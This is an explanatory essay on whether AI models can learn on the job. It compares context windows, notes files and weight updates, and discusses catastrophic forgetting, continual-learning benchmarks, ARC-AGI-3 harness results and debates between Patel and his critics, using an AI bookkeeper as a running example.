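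*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) partly tests Mallen's idea that the cache can take the place of new weights. The researchers placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed models a long sequence of steps between neighbouring words. The models' internal representations of the words came to match the grid. But when given examples of a rule such as "move two squares down" and asked to apply it to a new case, four open models mostly failed to use those representations, scoring about 40% on the smaller grid.

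When the prompt stated each word's coordinates explicitly, some models scored above 75%. The same structure was much more useful once it was written out, which suggests that Mallen is right to put his hopes in written explanations. The result also suggests that the hard part is getting models to write such explanations unaided. Lepori and colleagues found that leading reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning, had some success on the task but were unreliable.

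A full test would need a large model trained without material on one subject and given extra training in reasoning and note-taking. One copy would get the subject's textbooks in its context window. A second would get the textbooks and several weeks to write notes, and the developer would retrain the weights of a third on the same books. All three would attempt problems that the books don't solve. If the copy with notes did as well as the retrained copy, Byrnes would be wrong about this subject. If the copy with notes stopped improving after a few days while retraining kept helping, he would probably be right.

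This would be expensive and, if the subject were linear algebra, hard to interpret, because removing linear algebra would also remove much of physics, statistics and computing. A cheaper test could use an invented branch of mathematics whose definitions build on one another in stacks five, ten, twenty or forty deep. If models with more layers could handle deeper stacks, and unlimited writing made no difference, the limit that Byrnes describes would be real.

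### Six months in the context window

A context window might also fail simply because a job produces too much text. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published in June 2026, Patel first gives the case for relying on context alone. Models need far more training data than people do, but the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The relevant measure is therefore how quickly a model learns within a session, and that keeps improving. If the window could also hold a new employee's first six months of experience, the weights would not need to change.

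Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* offers a way to estimate how much text that is. It assumes that a worker reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds about 60,000 more. The total rounds up to 100,000 tokens a day, or 12 million over 120 working days. The largest context windows that Transformer mentions hold one to two million tokens, which is six to twelve times too small.

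Llama 3 70B couldn't read that much either, but its design is public, so it is useful for estimating the size of the cache. Each layer has eight sets of keys and values, known as heads. Each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number takes 16 bits, or two bytes:

- Per token in one layer: 2 (key and value) × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 4,096 bytes
- Per token in all 80 layers: 4,096 × 80 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB
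- For 12 million tokens: 327,680 × 12,000,000 ≈ 3.9 terabytes

The same text would take up about 50 megabytes as an ordinary file. The cache is also 28 times as large as the model's weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at the same precision.

That is a lot of memory for one worker, but not an impossible amount. The cache would fill about 14 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, at roughly $3.40 an hour each, based on figures from a reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning*. With standard attention, the chips have to read the whole cache for every token the model writes. That would cost about $460 per million tokens written, or $28 a day for a model that writes 60,000 tokens a day. Keeping the cache loaded around the clock would cost over $1,100 a day, so the operator would have to move it to cheaper storage whenever the model was idle. These rough estimates leave out the cost of initially reading the 12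 million tokens.

Much depends on what the model keeps:

| What the context holds after six months | Tokens | Size of cache |
|---|---|---|
| Everything read and thought, as text | 12 million | 3.9 terabytes |
| The same, with 8-bit numbers | 12 million | 2 terabytes |
| Notes of 10,000 tokens a day | 1.2 million | 390 gigabytes |
| Notes of 1,000 tokens a day | 120,000 | 39 gigabytes |
| Only the 100,000 tokens that a search finds most relevant | 100,000 | 33 gigabytes |
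| Two screenshots a second, eight hours a day | 1.7 billion | 570 terabytes |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of 250 tokens per screenshot. This row would matter for jobs that depend on what is on the screen as well as the words.

Notes and search reduce the cost so much that memory stops being the main obstacle. The difficulty is then deciding what to keep and finding it later. In the software change, the bookkeeper has to realise in the first week that the rounding rule is worth writing down. In the tenth week, it has to find that note when it knows only that two totals differ, and a search for "totals differ" may not turn up a note about rounding. A model can do better by searching its records with code and having copies of itself read different parts. According to another reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning*, this improved GPT-5's results on long inputs at a similar typical cost,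 but took several times as long.

A larger window wouldn't fully remove the problem of selection, because models can lose track of what they are doing well before their windows are full. Epoch AI mentions models that ran a simulated vending-machine business and lost large sums while much of their context window was still unused.

### Why Patel wants learning to return to the weights

Patel thinks a cache that grows with every day of work is the wrong kind of memory. He calculates that Llama 3 70B stores about 35 million times as much information per token in its cache as its weights store per token of training data. The weights have to compress what they take in, and he believes general understanding comes from this compression. A good employee develops sound intuitions about the job without remembering every day at work word for word.

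He also doubts that notes can pass on skills. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once, write down what went wrong, and hand the instrument to another beginner. He thinks it is wasteful for companies to run their models for billions of sessions without the models learning anything lasting.

The waste shows that learning in the weights would be valuable, but not that AGI requires it, since a fixed model could be wasteful and still do the work. The saxophone example is a better argument for necessity, though it applies best to skills that improve through practice. Much of the bookkeeper's new knowledge is closer to a list of facts, which notes can store well.

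Patel acknowledges that changing the weights takes a great deal of data. Cursor's Tab model can learn from use because it makes the same kind of prediction over 400 million times a day, and no single company's accounts produce nearly that many examples. He suggests two ways around this. In on-policy self-distillation, the developer trains the model to make the same predictions without the context of a long session as it does with that context. The bookkeeper would then treat the supplier's invoices correctly even with an empty notes file. Patel calls the second method dreaming and considers it much more speculative. The model builds a simulation of its job and practises there, changing its weights as it goes.

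Self-distillation can only transfer to the weights what the model has already learned in context. Patel thinks models learn well within a session but don't retain what they learn, so in his view the method could work. If Byrnes is right that models can't master deep new concepts from context, self-distillation would have nothing to transfer in those cases. He agrees that it would count as continual learning in form, since it changes the weights, but he doesn't expect it to let a closed group of models develop new fields. This disagreement matters for building an AI that can develop a new science, but not for building a better bookkeeper.

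### Do the methods already exist?

Knoche argues in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that learning in the weights may be closer than most people assume. An overhang here is an ability developers could build from existing methods but haven't yet built at scale. His main examples are two designs from Google Research.

Titans adds a small network whose weights change while the model reads. Surprising input causes larger changes, and old contents gradually fade. Hope extends the idea to most of the model. Some parts change quickly to take in new information, while others change slowly to preserve it. Both keep their long-term memory at a fixed size however much they read, so they avoid the growing cache that Patel objects to. In one test, a version of Llama 3 with Hope's memory system learned two rare languages in turn and retained nearly all of what it had learned of the first.

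So far, the experiments have been small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest complete Hope model had 1.3 billion, and Knoche's claim is conditional on the methods working at a much larger scale. The methods would also be expensive to offer to the public. A company saves money by serving many users together with one set of weights, and it would lose that saving if each user's copy changed separately. Knoche therefore expects companies to use the methods first where they can calculate the changes offline and share them among many users. He thinks the most interesting possibility is that firms might pay for their own model, trained continually on their documents and software.

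A reader of Knoche's essay thinks the designs may matter less than the data. Models train mostly on finished books and documents, which rarely show anybody failing, getting feedback and improving. He suggests that Titans might already be capable of a crude form of continual learning, but nobody would know because nobody has trained it on examples of such learning.

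## How well do deployed systems learn from experience when tested?

Developers rarely keep training a released model on data from its use, because training on new data tends to damage old skills. Most products instead learn by saving text. Researchers have tested both approaches. Models with fixed weights now learn unfamiliar rules very well within a session, but systems are much less reliable at building on experience from one task to the next.

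### Why new training damages old skills

Researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on a second task could overwrite what it had learned from the first, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents. To see how this happens, suppose a network with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training has set both weights to 1. Given the input (1, 1), it correctly answers 2.

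The developer then trains the network on one new example, in which the input (1, 0) should give 3. Training changes each weight according to how much it contributed to the error, and w₂ contributed nothing because x₂ was 0. So w₁ rises to 3, w₂ stays at 1, and the network now outputs 4 for the old input.

The network could have got both answers right, with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Training didn't reach those weights because nothing in the new example penalises a mistake on the old one. A language model has billions of weights, but each contributes to many skills, so it can forget in the same way.

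*Continual Learning in Transition* groups the classical remedies into four families, and most of them are easy to see in the two-weight network:

- Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones. Training on both inputs leads to 3 and −1.
- Gradient methods move the weights only in directions that leave old answers alone. Here that means lowering w₂ by as much as w₁ rises, which also ends at 3 and −1.
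- Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered before. A strong penalty on changing w₁ protects the old answer but stops the network from learning the new one.
- Architectural methods reserve separate weights for each task or add new ones, so the network may have to grow.

Researchers call the underlying conflict the trade-off between stability and plasticity. A network that changes easily also forgets easily.

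*Continual Learning in Transition* describes experiments in which successive rounds of fine-tuning damaged the domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension of language models with one to seven billion weights. The larger of these models lost more. Some of the loss was recoverable, because the models still had the knowledge and had only stopped applying it to the task. In other experiments, models with up to ten billion weights absorbed large amounts of new text with almost no loss, because the developers replayed a little of the old data and adjusted the learning rate. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) likewise reports that rehearsing old material preserves earlier language abilities, and that catastrophic forgetting returns without it.

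Forgetting is manageable for a lab that has the old training data and can test the updated model before releasing it, but it is a bigger problem for a model that updates itself every night on one company's ledgers.

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. In one experiment, they gave a network a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two kinds of photograph. The score for each task depended only on that task, so forgetting earlier ones did not lower it. In an earlier version of the paper, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear network achieves.

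As accuracy fell, more of the network's units stopped responding to any input, and its weights grew larger. The researchers kept resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values, which let the network go on learning. Their networks were tiny compared with a language model. The result is a reason to worry about years of continuous updates, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a few rounds of fine-tuning.

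### Updating the weights after release

One way to reduce forgetting is to limit which weights an update can change. Jessy Lin and colleagues did this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model includes a memory layer, a large table of slots, and uses only a few slots for each token. To teach the model a new fact, the method updates only the slots that the model uses heavily for that fact but rarely for ordinary training text.

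The researchers taught the model new facts in three ways and measured how much its score fell on Natural Questions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions:

| Method | What changes | Fall in score on old knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 89% |
| LoRA | A small add-on to the weights | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | A few memory slots | 11% |

The 11% loss is a large improvement, since all three methods learned the new facts about equally well. But losses would compound over repeated updates, and if each of ten batches of facts removed 11% of the remaining score, the model would keep about 31% of its original score. The test also covers facts with short answers, which a notes file can store without any such loss.

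Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026, trains a second network to read a document and produce a LoRA add-on for the model in a single pass. The model can then answer questions about the document without retraining and without having the document in its context window. When the researchers hid one fact in a long text, the model found it with near-perfect accuracy, even in texts more than four times as long as its context window. Training the second network takes a lot of computation, but processing each new document then takes little.

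The bookkeeper could use such an add-on to learn the firm's accounting handbook. Its original weights would not change, and the developer could remove the add-on if it caused trouble. But finding a hidden fact shows only that the model can store information, and combining a year of such add-ons into better judgement is harder.

Google Research's Nested Learning, the idea behind the Hope design, is more ambitious. It treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds.

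Cursor is unusual in doing something like this commercially. It updates the shared weights of its Tab model, which suggests the next edit to a programmer, according to which suggestions people accept. In a post from September 2025, the company explained how the rewards could work. Suppose it wants a suggestion to appear only if there is at least a 25% chance that the programmer will accept it. It can give the model 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

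0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the chance that the programmer accepts it is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion otherwise. Cursor reported that a new model trained in this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The company needed one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

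These are the company's own figures, but they show that a deployed model can learn from use at a commercial scale by updating its weights. Tab gets feedback within seconds and learns what programmers in general accept, so its results don't show that a general model could learn a particular job. Averaging across users would erase one finance director's preference about travel costs, for example.

### Separating learning from skill

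If the bookkeeper makes fewer mistakes in December than in January, it may have learned something, or December's invoices may have been easier. *Continual Learning Bench*, which Parth Asawa and colleagues released in June 2026, deals with this by running each system twice on the same problems. In one run the system keeps its experience, and in the other it starts afresh each time. The difference between the two runs, as a share of the possible improvement, is the gain:

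gain = (r₁ − r₀) ÷ (r_max − r₀)

Here r₁ is the average reward with experience, r₀ is the average reward without it, and r_max is the highest reward possible.

The benchmark has six sequences of 12 to 120 problems each. In one, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. Prices, for example, are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

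Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.21 per question on this task without experience and 0.55 with it. Its gain was (0.55 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21), or about 43%.

Few results were that good. Averaged over all six tasks, the highest gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window. The fairest comparison between kinds of memory comes from GPT-5.4, because the researchers ran that model with five of them:

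| What GPT-5.4 keeps | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| The full history, as far as it fits | 20.1% (± 9.1) | $18.40 |
| Memories that a tool called Mem0 extracts and retrieves | 20.2% (± 5.9) | $18.30 |
| A compacted history, in OpenAI's Codex | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | 8.6% (± 2.5) | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model edits itself | 7.8% (± 3.0) | $14.30 |

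The researchers conclude that keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. This looks right for the playbook and the notepad, but it is too strong for Mem0, which had the same gain as keeping the history, although its overall reward was lower.

The notepad is the closest match to the bookkeeper's notes file, and its results were very uneven. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it produced the largest improvement of any system at forecasting a furniture shop's sales, raising the average score from 0.36 to 0.84. At poker, the same model won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 when it kept notes. The opponents followed fixed strategies that a careful player could have worked out, so the notes should have helped.

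Transcripts show two typical failures. In the furniture task, one agent decided it had forecast too many sales of a king-size bed in New York, so it predicted flat sales for the next five years. After one more round of feedback, it decided the opposite and predicted growth of about 16% a year. It reacted to the latest score instead of weighing it against several years of data.

The other failure was not using helpful experience. An agent was estimating survival rates for 36 groups of patients, using one clinical study at a time. In the fifteenth study, 28 of the groups depended on variables that the new data lacked. The agent had seen those variables in earlier studies, but it concluded that the groups "don't apply here" and gave all 28 the same estimate, which earned it almost nothing for that study.

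A gain of 25% may be better than it sounds. In the database task, earning the maximum reward requires answering every question correctly without making any queries. No learner could do that on the first question, so even an excellent employee would fall well short of 100%. The models are also older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may do better. Still, a record that makes a player lose money is a bad sign, however high the maximum is. The benchmark compares only ways of keeping text, so it doesn't test whether changing the weights would work better.

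### Forgetting in the notes

Hu, Long and Wang (2026) found that when a system stores its experience as written notes, catastrophic forgetting comes back at retrieval. Notes were supposed to avoid the problem, because adding a line to a file doesn't erase an old one. But only some of the notes fit in the context window, so old and new experiences compete for space, and the model may never see an old note that is still in the file.

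Old notes can also mislead an agent. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested an agent that stored useful instructions as it repaired code, and found that instructions from one family of tasks could hurt it on another. Across 27 sequences of tasks, an agent that retrieved only instructions from the relevant family scored 0.063 higher than one that shared all its instructions across families, and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory. Sharing all the instructions was therefore slightly worse than never updating the memory.

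This result is encouraging for fixed models because a better filing system removed most of the harm without changing the weights. But the filing system depends on knowing which family a task belongs to, which is easy for an invoice but harder for two totals that differ for an unknown reason.

How much memory helps also depends on how closely the tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares sequences of coding, research and language reasoning tasks in which later tasks are designed to reuse evidence, workflows or partial solutions from earlier ones with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee any overlap. The related sequences clearly separated good memory designs from bad ones. On the ordinary sequences, and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse. *ContinualSkillBench* also finds that agents generally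 do better when they work through linked tasks in order, but the benefit varies a lot between models and subjects.

A real job contains both kinds of sequence. The bookkeeper's invoices have much in common, so a test of unrelated tasks would understate how useful its notes are. A test that always rewards reuse would overstate their usefulness, because the bookkeeper also has to recognise when last month's solution doesn't fit.

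*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, comes closer to ordinary office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. For example, an agent might compare two versions of a chip design, then diagnose a bug, adapt a fix, check its security and write a notice for customers. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent keeps its memory throughout. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

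These scores are hard to interpret as measures of learning. An agent passes an assignment only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, and the checklists average about 27 items. An agent that got each item right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 44% of assignments. Failing the first assignment also counts as failing the four after it. An agent that remembers everything could therefore still score badly because of occasional mistakes. On this benchmark, feedback and a second attempt raised the typical system's score by 5.3 percentage points, but that gain measures the value of another try rather than of months of memory.

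### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 isolates learning differently, by giving the system small turn-based games it has never seen, without instructions. The system has to explore, work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and then plan a route to the goal. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people, so slow trial and error results in a low score.

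GPT-6 Astra's results depend heavily on the harness, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own tools, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compact long histories. The scores at each level of reasoning effort were:

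| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the gap of about 36 points at maximum effort comes from what was still in the model's context when it chose its next move. Everything Astra learned about a game was in that context, and the harness controlled how much of it was kept.

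OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes an earlier experiment on how the official harness affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model could see what it had done but not the plan behind it. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Preserving the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

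The bottom row of the table suggests that a fuller record matters at least as much as private reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Astra scored only 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, so more reasoning did not make up for a less complete record.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. But the adapter score is a better guide to whether a complete system can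 learn, because people don't take such tests with most of their memory removed.

By that standard, Astra learned the games faster than people do. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In a separate set-up that let it run code, Astra built its own tools. For one maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving guards.

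This is strong evidence against the claim that a fixed model can't learn anything new. It is weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because his definition also takes into account what a system knew beforehand. The ARC-AGI-3 score is based only on actions in the game, and Astra started with far more knowledge from its training than any human player had. The games don't test Byrnes's argument about deep stacks of new concepts, since ARC Prize designed them to need only basic prior knowledge. ARC Prize describes the games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

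### Remembering for months

ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test retention. In the Standard harness, Astra's notes last only as long as the game. The score doesn't measure whether Astra could play the same game well three months and thousands of other tasks later, or whether it would notice that one rule had changed in the meantime.

*Continual Learning Bench* tests retention over a short period. In its poker task, the player faces an opponent who calls every bet for the first 20 hands, then a more aggressive one for 30 hands, and then the first opponent again. A player who remembers the first opponent should adjust as soon as that opponent returns. The researchers measured the benefit of old knowledge separately from quick adaptation to new circumstances, and some systems, including GPT-5.4 with its full history, gained almost nothing from old knowledge. These systems improved while the situation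 stayed the same, then lost the benefit when it changed.

Newer tests cover longer periods. *SCLATE* (2026) runs agents such as Claude Code and Codex through many sessions over days to weeks of simulated time. It finds that models differ widely in how they use the same memory, so a good score for one combination of model, harness and memory is weak evidence that another will do well. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning research projects and measures whether earlier projects change where an agent starts, what it tries and how good its final result is.

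A test of the bookkeeper's whole year could use the same approach. The agent would learn a rule in January, see part of it change in July, and not need it until December. The researchers would compare its December work with that of a copy whose January notes they had deleted. The test wouldn't need to take a year, because a text file doesn't degrade over time. The risk of losing the January rule comes from the thousands of notes the agent writes afterwards, and it can write those in a few days.

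## Can a system that does not learn on the job still do the job?

An AI bookkeeper that by December has forgotten a rule it was given in January has failed to learn, but its employer mostly cares whether the December accounts are right. They may be right anyway, because a colleague checks them or because the developer replaced the model with a better one in October. So tests of learning don't show whether a fixed model can do a whole job. That depends on how much of the job couldn't have been taught to the model in advance, and whether someone else can do that part.

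### What people pick up at work

Patel (2025) bases his case for learning on the job partly on the more than one hundred hours he had spent building language-model tools for his podcast. He asked the models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, even though short tasks that involve only words should suit a language model, and adjusting the instructions didn't help much. His human editors, by contrast, became extremely good. They noticed small things about what the audience liked and thought about how to improve, and nobody had to design training for each part of their work. He concludes that people are useful mainly because they build up context and examine their own failures, and less because of raw intelligence.

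He agrees that models learn something within a session. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad, but they improve once it has seen how he rewrites them. The model loses that understanding when the session ends. Automatic summaries don't always preserve it. Claude Code often reversed an improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

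Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that even if AI progress stalled completely, companies would automate white-collar work within five years, because data on the tasks is easy to collect. Patel thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. He expected models to do many of the tasks within these jobs fairly well, but he still hires a person for his transcripts.

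### Teaching each skill before release

AI companies could try to teach their models in advance whatever a job requires. Specialist firms already sell them practice environments where an AI learns to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, takes this as a sign that something is missing, since people don't rehearse every piece of software they might use. He argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

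Patel gives an example from a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thinks the reply overlooks that the biologist is valuable because her lab doesn't have to build a training programme for the way it prepares slides, then another for the next small task.

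This argument works when many customers share the cost of teaching a skill. In an invented example, Excel practice costs $5 million and serves 10 million users, which comes to 50 cents each. A macrophage detector for one lab's slides might cost only $20,000, but that lab would have to pay for all of it, and the next lab would need its own.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel accepts that training models in advance makes commercial sense for common tasks, though it is still very inefficient. By his estimate, a person has taken in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. Hundreds of human experts then write examples and marking guides for each extra skill.

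Larger models probably won't fix the inefficiency by themselves. Patel relies here on the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 and which predicts a model's error, or loss, from its size and its training data:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

In this formula, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants, with a about 0.34 and b about 0.28. When a developer divides its computing power optimally between N and D, the size term A/Nᵃ is about 0.8 times the data term B/Dᵇ. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.8 times as large for the same loss. That would reduce the data it needs by a factor of 1.8^(1/0.28), or a little over eight. Patel rounds this to ten, and he puts the gap between people and models at thousands to millions. But the formula covers only training from scratch,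 and how quickly a trained model adapts to something new matters more for learning a job.

The choice Patel offered in December also leaves out some possibilities. A company might teach its models Excel to earn money now, even if it expects them to learn on the job in two years. The labs also hope that practice on enough different tasks will make models better at learning in general. If so, this practice could produce the learner that Patel says is missing.

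Patel is more persuasive about company-specific skills. He says that people underrate how much most jobs depend on them, and that nobody can automate even a single job by training in a predefined set of skills. Suppose each job consists of 20 tasks, and each task has a 5% chance of needing something that only experience at the firm can teach. A fixed model could do 95% of all tasks, but it could do every task in only about 36% of jobs (0.95²⁰). This model falls far short of Patel's working definition of AGI, which is the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. It might meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which refers to economically valuable work rather than whole jobs.

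### Jobs that nobody can rehearse

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel adds a different limit on advance training, which is that practice has to be repeatable as well as checkable. He uses this to explain why models have improved more slowly at using a computer than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an online order went through. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same change to identical copies of a program, but they can't all attempt the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Developers can build replicas of popular websites instead, and he expects rapid progress once models can build these replicas themselves.

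Nobody can build a replica of a market or an electorate. A new business may take years to succeed or fail, and its founder can't rerun those years with one decision changed to see whether it mattered. Patel thinks court cases, trading and election campaigns can't be rerun this way either. He asks whether a model trained only on repeatable tasks could have given Lyndon Johnson better advice than his own judgment on how to win a Senate seat in Texas in 1948, or built SpaceX starting with $100 million in 2002.

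But people can't rehearse these things either. A first-time founder applies what they learned elsewhere and learns a lot from each setback. Patel's underlying point is therefore about sample efficiency, because a system that learned as much from one failure as a good founder does wouldn't need a simulator. He says it is an open question whether training on repeatable tasks can produce such a system. As a hint that it can't, he quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told him that models may do worse on long contexts if they trained on short ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into this, and he probably is, since Amodei was talking about input length, not about whether skill at one kind of work carries over to another.

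Almost nobody could have built SpaceX, so few definitions of AGI would require it. But ordinary jobs contain smaller versions of the same problem. If the bookkeeper presses a supplier too hard over a late credit note, the supplier may withdraw its favourable terms, and the bookkeeper can't go back and try a politer approach.

### Does a machine have to work like an employee?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks Patel is wrong to use people as the model. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he predicts that language-model systems will learn continually but not in the way people do, just as he thinks they already reason without reasoning like people. He compares developers to aircraft engineers who have given up on building a bird and are turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a Boeing 737. He believes AGI already exists and doesn't have to be a drop-in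 replacement for a human worker. He expects more scale and better use of context to produce something indistinguishable from human learning, without a new kind of algorithm.

Lambert's comparison is a good answer to anyone who says the weights must change because brains change, but it is a weaker answer to Patel, because his complaint that his tools didn't improve is about results. Later evidence is mixed. GPT-6 Astra did far better on unfamiliar games when its harness preserved more context, as Lambert would expect, but the systems in *Continual Learning Bench* gained only modestly from experience.

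Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, finds ordinary remedies for most of Patel's examples. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, he can load a collection of them at the start of every session. If a model keeps undoing an improvement to a program, somebody can explain the improvement in a code comment, as human programmers do, though Mowshowitz hadn't tested whether this would work. He also disputes the saxophone comparison from Patel's essay, in which each beginner has only the previous student's notes, because a user can restart the same model from the same state as often as they like, give it far longer instructions than any student could read, and let it write a program that controls a robot saxophonist.

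He also points out how much employers and societies invest in training people. Many employees aren't profitable for years, and an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency that loses money for the hospital. Few firms have spent anything comparable on fitting a model to one job. A firm that did could train a specialist model, build tools for it and have it pass unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, as junior staff do.

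A system that refers unfamiliar cases to a supervisor can work if those cases are rare. If an AI bookkeeper handles 500 invoices a week and refers 2% of them, it asks ten questions, which is tolerable. If it refers 30%, the supervisor has to deal with 150 invoices and is doing much of the job. A junior employee learns from the answers and asks fewer questions each month, but a model that does not learn on the job has to rely on its notes to do the same.

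Mowshowitz's broader reply is that firms would reorganize work around what models can do rather than give up because models don't fit into "human-shaped holes". In the 20-task example, a company could give all the tasks that depend on local experience to a few people. Models would then do 95% of the work without fully replacing many of the existing jobs. He and Patel could both be right in that case, because Mowshowitz is predicting how much the economy would change and Patel is predicting whether a model could take over a person's job as it stands. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, Patel still holds that AIs can't do whole jobs as well as people if all they can carry from one session to the next is written notes.

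Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on Patel's June 2025 essay, doubts that the inability to learn on the job is usually what holds models back. He noted that models then fell short of human programmers who had only three hours for a task, which leaves little time to learn anything on the job. The models failed because they were confused or bad at acting independently. Models have since improved a great deal at such tasks without learning on the job, which supports his view. It also means that the inability to learn may account for a larger share of the tasks models still fail.

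### When the developer learns and the model doesn't

A developer can regularly replace a fixed model with a new version trained on its mistakes. If it does, a customer who uses the model for bookkeeping gets better bookkeeping over time, even though no single model learns on the job.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the usual definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. People call a child intelligent because it learns well, and an expert intelligent because of what they can do. AI developers routinely separate the two. A development process produces new skills, and the released systems use them to provide services, such as translating a document, without having to learn anything more. Developing new services can itself be one of these services. In Drexler's view, the general ability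 belongs to the whole arrangement, and no single agent needs to have it. He was writing before chatbots became common and had many specialised systems in mind, but the separation applies equally well to one general model that its developer keeps replacing.

Replacing the model with a newer release works for public knowledge that isn't urgent. If the tax authority changes a rule in July, the developer can include the change in September's release, and the October return will be correct. With monthly releases, the average delay for a new fact is two weeks, plus the time for training and testing. But the developer won't learn that one of a company's suppliers bills in two currencies unless the company shares its records, and even then the fact is useless to every other customer.

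The bookkeeper can put that fact in its notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* likewise relies on notes for information about the job and on the next generation of models for gains in intelligence. In its example, a model has a context window of a million tokens, a task takes up half of the window, and each task adds about 1,000 tokens of notes. The other half can hold notes from 500 tasks, which would take about two years to fill at one task per working day. By then the developer would have replaced the model several times, and each new model can read its predecessor's notes.

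The blogger nathom, in *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, thinks this kind of retraining can't fully automate jobs. If Anthropic trained a new model every month on successful Claude Code sessions, each model would have a better "world model" (its general understanding of how things work) but not a better "world state" (its record of how things stand at the moment). This is a sound objection to relying on new releases alone, but it is weaker against releases combined with notes, because a notes file can hold much of the current state.

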